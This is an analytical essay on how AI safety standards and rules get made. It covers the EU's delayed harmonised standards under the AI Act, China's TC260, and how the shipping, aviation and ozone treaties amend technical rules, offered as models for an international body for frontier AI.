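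The Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* mentions only work on high-risk systems. CEN and CENELEC are prioritising that work. According to the November 2025 edition of the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, their Technical Board stopped registering proposals unconnected with the Commission's request on 30 September 2025. The pause lasts until the working groups have dealt with comments from the public enquiries, several of which began only in May 2026. A harmonised standard on how to mitigate systemic risk is therefore probably years away, and until then developers will have to rely on the Code.

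### Late drafts and one finished standard

The delays on high-risk systems suggest how long that could take. The dates below come from three catalogue entries: iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN 18282*.

| Draft standard | Enquiry due | Enquiry began | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 12 February 2025 | 7 May 2026 | About 15 months |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12 February 2025 | 28 May 2026 | About 15 months |
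| Cybersecurity | 27 August 2025 | 7 May 2026 | About 8 months |

The exception is EN 18286, on quality management. The working group agreed the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, but the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal only about a year later, on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports.

EN 18286 covers the internal procedures a company uses to keep its systems in line with the Act, such as documentation and control over the product's life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything", because EN 18286 leaves questions such as how accurate or secure a system should be to the standards that are still unfinished.

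Consensus is only one cause of the delay. According to ETUC's December edition, Commission officials told JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen that the main problem was a shortage of technical expertise. A presentation published by the Council of the EU gave other reasons: the standards are complex and the first of their kind, many of the experts had never drafted a standard, and consensus "does take time". The risk management draft alone attracted more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text. The Commission also added to the work, because its comments on the cybersecurity draft led the experts to rewrite it.

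### The shortcut of October 2025

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted two exceptional measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). First, they asked JTC 21 to form a small group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments". Second, they allowed a draft to skip the formal vote if countries had supported it at the enquiry stage.

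Both measures weaken the duty to resolve objections. A small group that receives final comments can read an objection and decide not to change the text. When a draft skips the formal vote, the committee has to leave comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard. Suppose a consumer organisation points out during the enquiry that a test for bias ignores disabled applicants. Normally, the committee would consider the point before the final vote. Without that vote, it could publish the standard with the test unchanged, and once the Commission had cited the standard, companies could rely on the faulty test until a new version came out.

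MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that leaders of several of the projects asked to return to the normal process. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that committee members warned the measures could undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that the public enquiry remained open to everyone. JTC 21's chair then drew up a plan to carry out the measures while taking the experts' concerns into account.

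The boards hoped the shortcut would have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, but the catalogue now gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date for the risk management standard. EN 18286 went through a formal vote despite the shortcut, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*.

### Postponing the law

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, when it was clear that the standards would not be ready, the Commission proposed that the duties apply only once standards and other support were available. Under this proposal, slow work in a private committee would have delayed the duties.

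The EU's legislators adopted fixed dates instead, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Duties for uses such as hiring and law enforcement now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Those for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws start in August 2028. Fixed dates are better because a company gains less by prolonging an argument if its duties will start anyway. But these dates replace an earlier set that was also fixed, so companies have seen that fixed dates can be postponed.

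The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards it requested are late or don't deal adequately with fundamental rights. Representatives of the member states must approve these specifications. Companies that follow them get the same presumption of compliance as those that follow a harmonised standard.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission called the delay a concern but said it had no current plans for common specifications. It preferred to fill the gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate. Its reluctance is understandable, since it blamed the delay on a shortage of experts and would have needed many of the same people to write common specifications. But the Commission's power to adopt them gives JTC 21 little reason to hurry while it has no plans to do so.

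In October 2026 the Commission proposed to reform standard-setting in general. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to set clearer deadlines, clarify when it can use common specifications, and cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. Four years is still a long time in AI; OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four years before the proposal.

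### Private authors of public law

Although private bodies write harmonised standards, the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that such a standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. The Court reasoned that the Commission starts and monitors the work, and that the standard has legal effects only after publication. The case involved a harmonised standard for stone used in construction. An Irish builder had sued a supplier because the stone under a new building in Dublin contained pyrite, which swelled and caused cracks.

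The Court can therefore interpret harmonised standards. If a company and a regulator disagree about a phrase in EN 18286, the judges can settle its meaning, whatever its drafters intended. The ruling also limited the presumption of compliance, which did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the supplier had kept its contract. A company that follows a standard may therefore still lose a lawsuit brought by a customer.

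CEN and CENELEC's members sell the standards, and the Commission refused to give two nonprofit organisations copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people need to be able to read the law.

The Commission applies this ruling only to standards it has cited. It argues that drafts, agendas and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants.

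Anjinho was investigating a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that had asked the Commission for the minutes and the experts' affiliations. The Commission had replied that it did not hold them. Its officials attend the meetings and several can open the committee's online folders, but the Commission regards those documents as belonging to CEN and CENELEC. On 25 November 2026 Anjinho found no maladministration, in a decision summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Anjinho was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways it could encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

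People who think a standard is too weak therefore have few ways to contest it. They can comment during the enquiry, if they hear of it in time. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection, but a charity or a rejected job applicant has to persuade one of them to do so. The Commission can respond to an objection by withdrawing or restricting the reference.

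### Who sits on JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory complained that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission replied that, in a March 2025 questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this figure because outsiders cannot open the platform that holds the results, and the platform's list of members shows only which national body appointed each person. An "independent" expert might be a consultant with clients in the industry, which is why the Observatory wanted consultants to name their clients. The Commission acknowledges having no official statistics.

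A head count also leaves out how much time each person can give. If reading, checking and discussing each of the 400 requests on the risk management draft took an hour, one expert would need 400 hours, or ten working weeks, for that draft alone. JTC 21 has 35 standards in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. A large company can assign an employee to every draft it cares about, while ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year in EU operating grants for its standards work in all industries.

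Other interests have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, runs the working group on the quality and risk management standards. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and the trade union confederation ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the Copenhagen meeting, including representatives of equality bodies and children's rights campaigners.

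The Observatory wanted JTC 21 to adopt rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude the companies that build AI systems, and much of the technical knowledge with them. This objection is a good reason to let those companies take part, but it doesn't explain why the public can't be told who employs each expert. Under the standards bodies' code of conduct, participants must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent, unless official minutes already include them.

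### TC260 and state direction

China's National Technical Committee 260, or TC260, writes standards on cybersecurity and now on AI. Companies and research institutes help draft them, but the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guides the work. A government authority issues the national standards. The committee's formal voting rule is close to that of ISO and IEC, but the government decides which standards to start, and an objection from a company or a consumer group cannot hold up a text the government wants.

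TC260's most general text on AI is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which it publishes with CNCERT, the national computer emergency team. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes it as non-binding guidance on risks inherent in the technology, risks from its uses and risks to society. The first version appeared in September 2024. Version 2.0, a year later, added "prevent loss of control" as a principle and called for more agreement on a joint response to that risk. The framework also grades risks by a system's use, scale and level of intelligence. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026.

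CNCERT organised specialist institutes, researchers and companies to write version 2.0 under the regulator's guidance. They were advisers, though their advice may have been as good as that of JTC 21's experts. CNCERT and TC260 could publish without resolving the advisers' disagreements. The chairs of the EU's Code of Practice had similar freedom, but they published drafts before the final version.

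The framework is not binding, but it influences texts that have more practical force. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer generative AI services able to influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. In April 2025 China issued a standard, GB/T 45654-2025, with concrete criteria for that assessment in 31 categories of risk. The standard is officially only "recommended", but a company whose model meets the criteria knows what to show the regulator, while one that ignores them has to persuade the regulator in some other way. A harmonised standard gives a European company a similar advantage, except that the presumption of compliance also binds the regulator.

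TC260 works quickly. Its guide to generative AI emergencies, which sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, went from a draft in December 2024 to a final text in September 2025. For most of those nine months, JTC 21's draft on risk management was overdue for enquiry.

China's speed has not produced much detail on catastrophic risks, though. Zhang and colleagues found that the country's rules mainly address content and security. The 2023 rules require models to uphold "core socialist values", so the safety assessment is partly political. The most specific Chinese thresholds that Zhang and colleagues describe come from a voluntary framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which has "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make developers adopt such frameworks. The idea has some support in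 industry. People from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which in November recommended setting capability thresholds before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

### Does the detail need consensus?

Comparing TC260's framework with a harmonised standard exaggerates China's advantage in speed, because non-binding guidance is easier to finish than a text that limits what a regulator can do. The Code of Practice is a closer match for the framework, and Europe wrote it in under a year. The EU can therefore produce detail quickly when it doesn't require consensus, but it loses the assurance that someone has answered the main objections.

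That assurance matters most when a text protects companies from the regulator. The companies that benefit from the presumption of compliance help write the standard, so others need some power to resist a weak one. Consensus gives them that power, at least if they can afford to attend. It also helps bring out what engineers know, because a drafter who has to answer an objection learns why a test will not work. Companies are also more likely to use a standard, and less likely to fight it in court, if they helped write it.

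Only "sustained" opposition counts against consensus, and sustaining it through years of meetings costs money. A company that dislikes a strict test may gain almost as much by objecting until the deadline passes as by winning the argument, since a late standard has already led the EU to postpone the law once. Nobody has shown that any company did this deliberately, but outsiders cannot check while the minutes are confidential.

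Dropping consensus halfway through, as the boards did in October 2025, doesn't solve this problem. The small drafting group consists of experts who were already active, and employers with money to spare can most easily keep them active. The measure may therefore let well-staffed companies keep their influence over the text while removing other members' power to delay it.

It would be better to keep consensus for harmonised standards and make delay less rewarding. The EU could refuse to move the new dates, prepare common specifications for use if a standard is late, and publish the minutes and the name of each expert's employer. It could also pay for consumer groups and unions to send more people, which would cost little compared with the delay.

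For frontier models, consensus also suits some subjects better than others. Requirements for test documentation, evaluator independence and the contents of incident reports will probably change slowly enough for a committee to handle. The level at which a model's help with a weapon becomes unacceptable is harder to set, because the evidence can change with each new model.

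## Treaties on shipping, aviation and ozone: updating rules without unanimity

A treaty, like any change to it, normally binds only the states that accept it. If every government had to approve every new rule about lifeboats, many rules would be out of date before they took effect. In three older treaties, on ships, aircraft and the ozone layer, governments avoided this problem by agreeing on a goal and on a procedure for changing most of the technical rules without every government approving each change. In autumn 2026 several governments called for an international body for frontier AI, but they have not said how it would make decisions.

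### Ships: silence counts as consent

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) covers ship construction, fire protection, life-saving equipment, radio and other subjects. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. States adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none took effect, because governments were too slow to accept them.

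The 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance, in which an amendment takes effect unless enough states object by a deadline. Article VIII, which i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces, sets out the usual steps:

1. A government proposes an amendment. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, circulates it at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
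2. The committee votes, and every party to the convention may take part. Adoption needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and at least a third of all parties must be present.
3. Governments have two years to object, or a different period of at least one year if the same two-thirds majority chooses it.
4. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the deadline.

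An amendment is blocked if more than a third of the parties object. An online edition of the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS Convention)* (1974) lists 162 parties in May 2016, when 55 objections would have been enough. The convention now has about 168 parties, so it takes about 57. Under the 1960 rule, about 112 governments would have to accept each amendment before it took effect.

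The tonnage test protects the states with the most ships. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's tonnage, so with one or two other large registries they could block an amendment that every other state wanted.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used tacit acceptance to add a security code for ships and ports. The code required ships to carry security plans and appoint security officers. A conference adopted it in December 2002, and it took effect less than 19 months later, on 1 July 2004, close to the 18-month minimum that Article VIII allows.

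A state that objects in time doesn't have to apply the amendment, but its ships could face extra inspections in foreign ports. Each government certifies that its ships meet the rules, and other governments normally accept those certificates, but they may disregard an objector's certificates on the matters the amendment covers, such as new fire rules. A state that only needs more time can usually exempt itself for up to a year, and the others must still accept its certificates.

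The state where a ship is registered interprets the rules first, and many of them require only that equipment be "to the satisfaction of the Administration", meaning that state's maritime authority. Registries can therefore attract owners by reading the rules leniently. Inspectors in foreign ports limit this leniency because they can detain ships they consider unsafe. The IMO's committee also publishes agreed interpretations of vague passages, but none of the convention's thirteen articles provides for taking disputes to court.

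### Aircraft: states declare their differences

The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which now has 193 member states. Its Council writes standards on subjects such as pilot licences and airworthiness, and publishes them as annexes to the convention. Under Article 90, a new standard needs the votes of two-thirds of the Council, or 24 of its 36 members. The standard then takes effect after three months, or longer if the Council chooses, unless a majority of member states (at least 97) disapprove.

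Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or considers different rules necessary, but it must notify ICAO of the difference. If the Council amends an existing standard, a state that will not change its own rules to match has 60 days to give notice. ICAO then informs the other members, so an airline can find out where foreign practice differs from what its pilots expect, if governments report honestly. ICAO's auditors have repeatedly found states that neither followed a standard nor gave notice of the difference.

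As with shipping, the pressure to comply comes mostly from other states, which have to recognise a country's licences and certificates only if it meets the minimum standards. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator found that Mexico's authority fell short of ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023.

The disappearance of Malaysia Airlines flight 370 in March 2014 led the Council to adopt a standard for tracking airliners over the oceans at least every 15 minutes. The Council adopted it 20 months later, in November 2015, and gave airlines three years to prepare before it applied in November 2018.

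Each state interprets the standards when it applies them. According to ICAO's *Settlement of disputes under Chapter XVIII of the Chicago Convention*, if two states disagree and cannot settle the matter by negotiation, the Council decides. No Council member may vote on a dispute to which it is a party. The losing state can appeal to the International Court of Justice or to an arbitration tribunal.

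This procedure is slow, and governments act as the judges. In 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia for the 2014 missile strike that destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine. In May 2025 the Council found that Russia had broken the convention, the first time it had decided such a dispute on its merits. Russia appealed to the Court.

### Ozone: a majority can bind the states that voted against it

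The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of listed chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members can tighten these limits through an "adjustment", which also binds states that opposed it.

Members must first try to reach consensus. If they cannot, an adjustment needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other countries. Suppose 180 countries vote, 135 of them developing and 45 not. If 130 developing countries and 20 others vote in favour, the adjustment has 150 of the 180 votes but fails, because it needed 23 of the 45 other countries.

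An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies members. A state that objects cannot opt out. It can leave the treaty on a year's notice, but the Protocol then bars the remaining members from trading the listed chemicals with it.

Adding a chemical to the list is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The members used both procedures in London in June 1990. The original Protocol had required them to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans. New evidence showed that this would not be enough, so they adjusted the target to a complete phase-out by 2000. The adjustment bound every member by March 1991. The amendment, which added carbon tetrachloride and other chemicals, took effect in August 1992, and only for the states that had ratified it by then.

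The members have adopted every adjustment by consensus, without needing a vote. The possibility of a vote still influences the negotiations, since a government that knows it could lose has a reason to compromise beforehand.

The members also interpret the Protocol together at their regular meetings. In 1989, they clarified when a chemical inside a product counts as a controlled substance. A committee examines states that miss their targets, and the members then decide whether to offer help, issue a warning or suspend some of a state's rights under the treaty.

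### A core that is hard to change and annexes that are easier

In all three treaties, states can change the core provisions only by accepting or ratifying an amendment, but they can change the technical rules more easily.

| | Ships (SOLAS) | Aircraft (Chicago Convention) | Ozone (Montreal Protocol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the core | Two-thirds of all parties must accept the change | At least two-thirds of all members must ratify it | Each state must ratify the amendment before it is bound |
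| Changing the technical rules | Two-thirds of those voting, unless enough states object | Two-thirds of the Council, unless a majority of members disapprove | Two-thirds of those voting, with majorities in both groups |
| A state that objects | Is exempt, but others may disregard its certificates | May differ, but must say so | Must comply or leave |
| Who interprets | The state of registration, then port inspectors | Each state, then the Council, then a court or tribunal | The members' meeting |

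Amending the core treaty can take much longer than updating the standards. In 2016 ICAO's members agreed to enlarge the Council from 36 seats to 40 and to add seats to the commission that advises it on technical matters. Both changes amended the treaty itself, and each needed 128 ratifications. ATC News' *International community enhances governance of global aviation* reports that Ecuador supplied the last one. The process took about ten years, during which the Council adopted many new standards.

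A treaty's core protects states from unexpected obligations. A government that has promised to cut CFCs knows that others may tighten the schedule but cannot extend its promise to a different industry, so it can accept majority decisions on the schedule. It also matters which rules go in the core and which in the annexes, because states have the same reason as a company or an agency to use the easier procedure. The security code for ships went into the SOLAS annex, although the convention was about fires and sinkings and had until then contained little on terrorism.

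Another drawback of tacit acceptance is that it counts silence as consent, whether a government supports an amendment or its only maritime expert had no time to read it. Small states with few officials are therefore more likely to be bound by amendments they have not reviewed.

### What governments have proposed for AI

No treaty of this kind exists for frontier AI. The closest thing to a plan for one is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an initiative led by Finland and Norway. Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission endorsed it on 21 September 2026. They ask companies for testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

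The signatories include Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) counted 26 countries four days later, still without the United States or China. The call leaves open how the institution would vote, whether its standards would be binding, and who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold. The last question had already arisen with the companies in Seoul, which set their own thresholds.

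Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. Prime Minister Mark Carney discussed it with other leaders in September, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026), and his AI minister, Evan Solomon, has raised it with G7 counterparts. Solomon said on 3 December that something had to be set up very quickly, Karadeglija reports in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026). The open letter urging the EU to fully enforce its frontier AI rules also asked the EU to support the board, Uuk reports. Canada has not published a decision rule for the board.

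The name of Canada's board suggests that it is modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which Carney used to chair. The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities and takes decisions by consensus. Those decisions are not binding, as its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) states on its opening page. The consultancy Eurasia Group had earlier proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" by analogy with the financial one. If Canada's board followed this pattern, it could start quickly, because governments risk little by joining a body that cannot outvote or bind them, but it could do little about a government that ignored it.

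A third possibility is to build on the network of national AI institutes that ten members, including the United States, the UK, Japan and the EU, launched in November 2024. China is not a member. The institutes compare test methods and run joint tests. The network cannot make rules for its members, so it has not needed a procedure for overruling a member that objects. An institute's opinion has legal force only if its own government grants it.

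Other efforts are even less specific about procedure. At a meeting on 9 November, governments, researchers and large AI companies agreed the Paris declaration, promising to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to pass on warnings when something serious goes wrong, according to Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026). Eight days later, Carney met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. In its account of the meeting, Canada promised closer cooperation on AI governance but named no coordinating body or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

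### Few developers and two rival powers

The voting rules in the older treaties rely on many states having a stake in the industry. They are hard to adapt to frontier AI because only a few companies develop frontier models, most of them in the United States and China.

If an AI treaty copied the tonnage test and let states with half of the world's AI computing power block an amendment, the United States could probably block one alone. Copying the Montreal rule would not help much if the two groups were states with frontier developers and states without. If the first group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. Counting France, Canada and South Korea as developer states would remove the vetoes, but those three could then outvote the United States and China, and neither would be likely to accept that.

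A rule with two vetoes is still better than unanimity among sixty members, because the other 58 could no longer block an amendment. Having few producers can also make a treaty easier to run. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs in the 1980s, and its support for controls helped make the Montreal Protocol possible. However, DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas an AI developer that gives up a dangerous ability may have nothing to sell in its place.

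Rivalry is the more serious obstacle. States can agree on lifeboats because a safer ship gives nobody a military advantage, but governments see advanced AI as a source of power over each other. In February, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and in September the United States was still rejecting regulation while other countries signed the Finnish-Norwegian call, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). EU officials hope that the Democrats' victory in November's congressional elections will make agreement easier, Uuk reports. But the president negotiates treaties, and ratifying one requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

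Rival states have nevertheless updated technical rules, even on weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the chemicals it controls in an annex, which members can change without a full amendment. In November 2019, twenty months after the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury, they added that family of nerve agents to the list. The United States and Russia each sponsored part of the change, although the UK blamed Russia for the attack. Members acted by consensus, so the case is evidence that rivals can agree to change an annex, but it doesn't show that they will accept being outvoted.

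A group of willing states could also start without the United States and China and use access to their own markets as leverage. Under SOLAS, an objecting state's ships still have to enter foreign ports. An AI treaty could similarly let its members refuse models that had not passed a recognised evaluation. This would work only if the members were prepared to go without the best American and Chinese models, and so far their own companies and ministries have shown little willingness to do so.

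### Checking compliance and keeping up

An inspector can count a ship's lifeboats, and scientists can measure banned chemicals in the air. In 2018, data from monitoring stations showed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. But nobody can measure the abilities of a secret AI model from a distance. Inspectors could find the data centres that large training runs need, but they could not tell from the electricity use what a model can do, and anyone who has copied the finished model can run it somewhere else.

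The aviation and shipping treaties did not start with strong verification. ICAO began compulsory safety audits of member states in 1999, and the IMO made its audits compulsory in 2016, both decades after the treaties themselves. An AI body could also begin by checking things that are easier to confirm, such as whether a company gave evaluators the promised access or reported an incident that the victim had also reported. But relying on trust for a long period would be riskier with AI. A state that neglects aviation safety mainly endangers its own passengers, so it has its own reasons to improve, whereas a state may benefit from hiding an AI project.

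Speed is also a problem. The ordinary SOLAS procedure takes at least two years, with at least six months before the committee considers a proposal, a year for objections and six months before the amendment takes effect. A Montreal adjustment takes about a year, with six months' notice of the proposal and six months after the decision. Both take longer than the roughly seven months in which OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity.

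States chose these periods and could choose shorter ones for AI, such as the three months that EU legislators normally have to object to a delegated act. But a short deadline makes governments more likely to consent by accident, especially if they employ nobody who can evaluate a frontier model. It would be safer to use short deadlines only for test methods and reporting forms, and to give states longer to consider changes to thresholds.

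The Finnish-Norwegian idea of convening states when a model crosses a threshold would avoid some of the delay, because governments could meet before agreeing on a new rule. Someone would still have to determine that the model had crossed the threshold, and if that required consensus, the developer's home government could block the meeting by disputing the test results. The institution could adopt the ICAO Council's rule that a state may not vote on a case in which it is a party, and treat a state as a party to any case about a model built by one of its companies.
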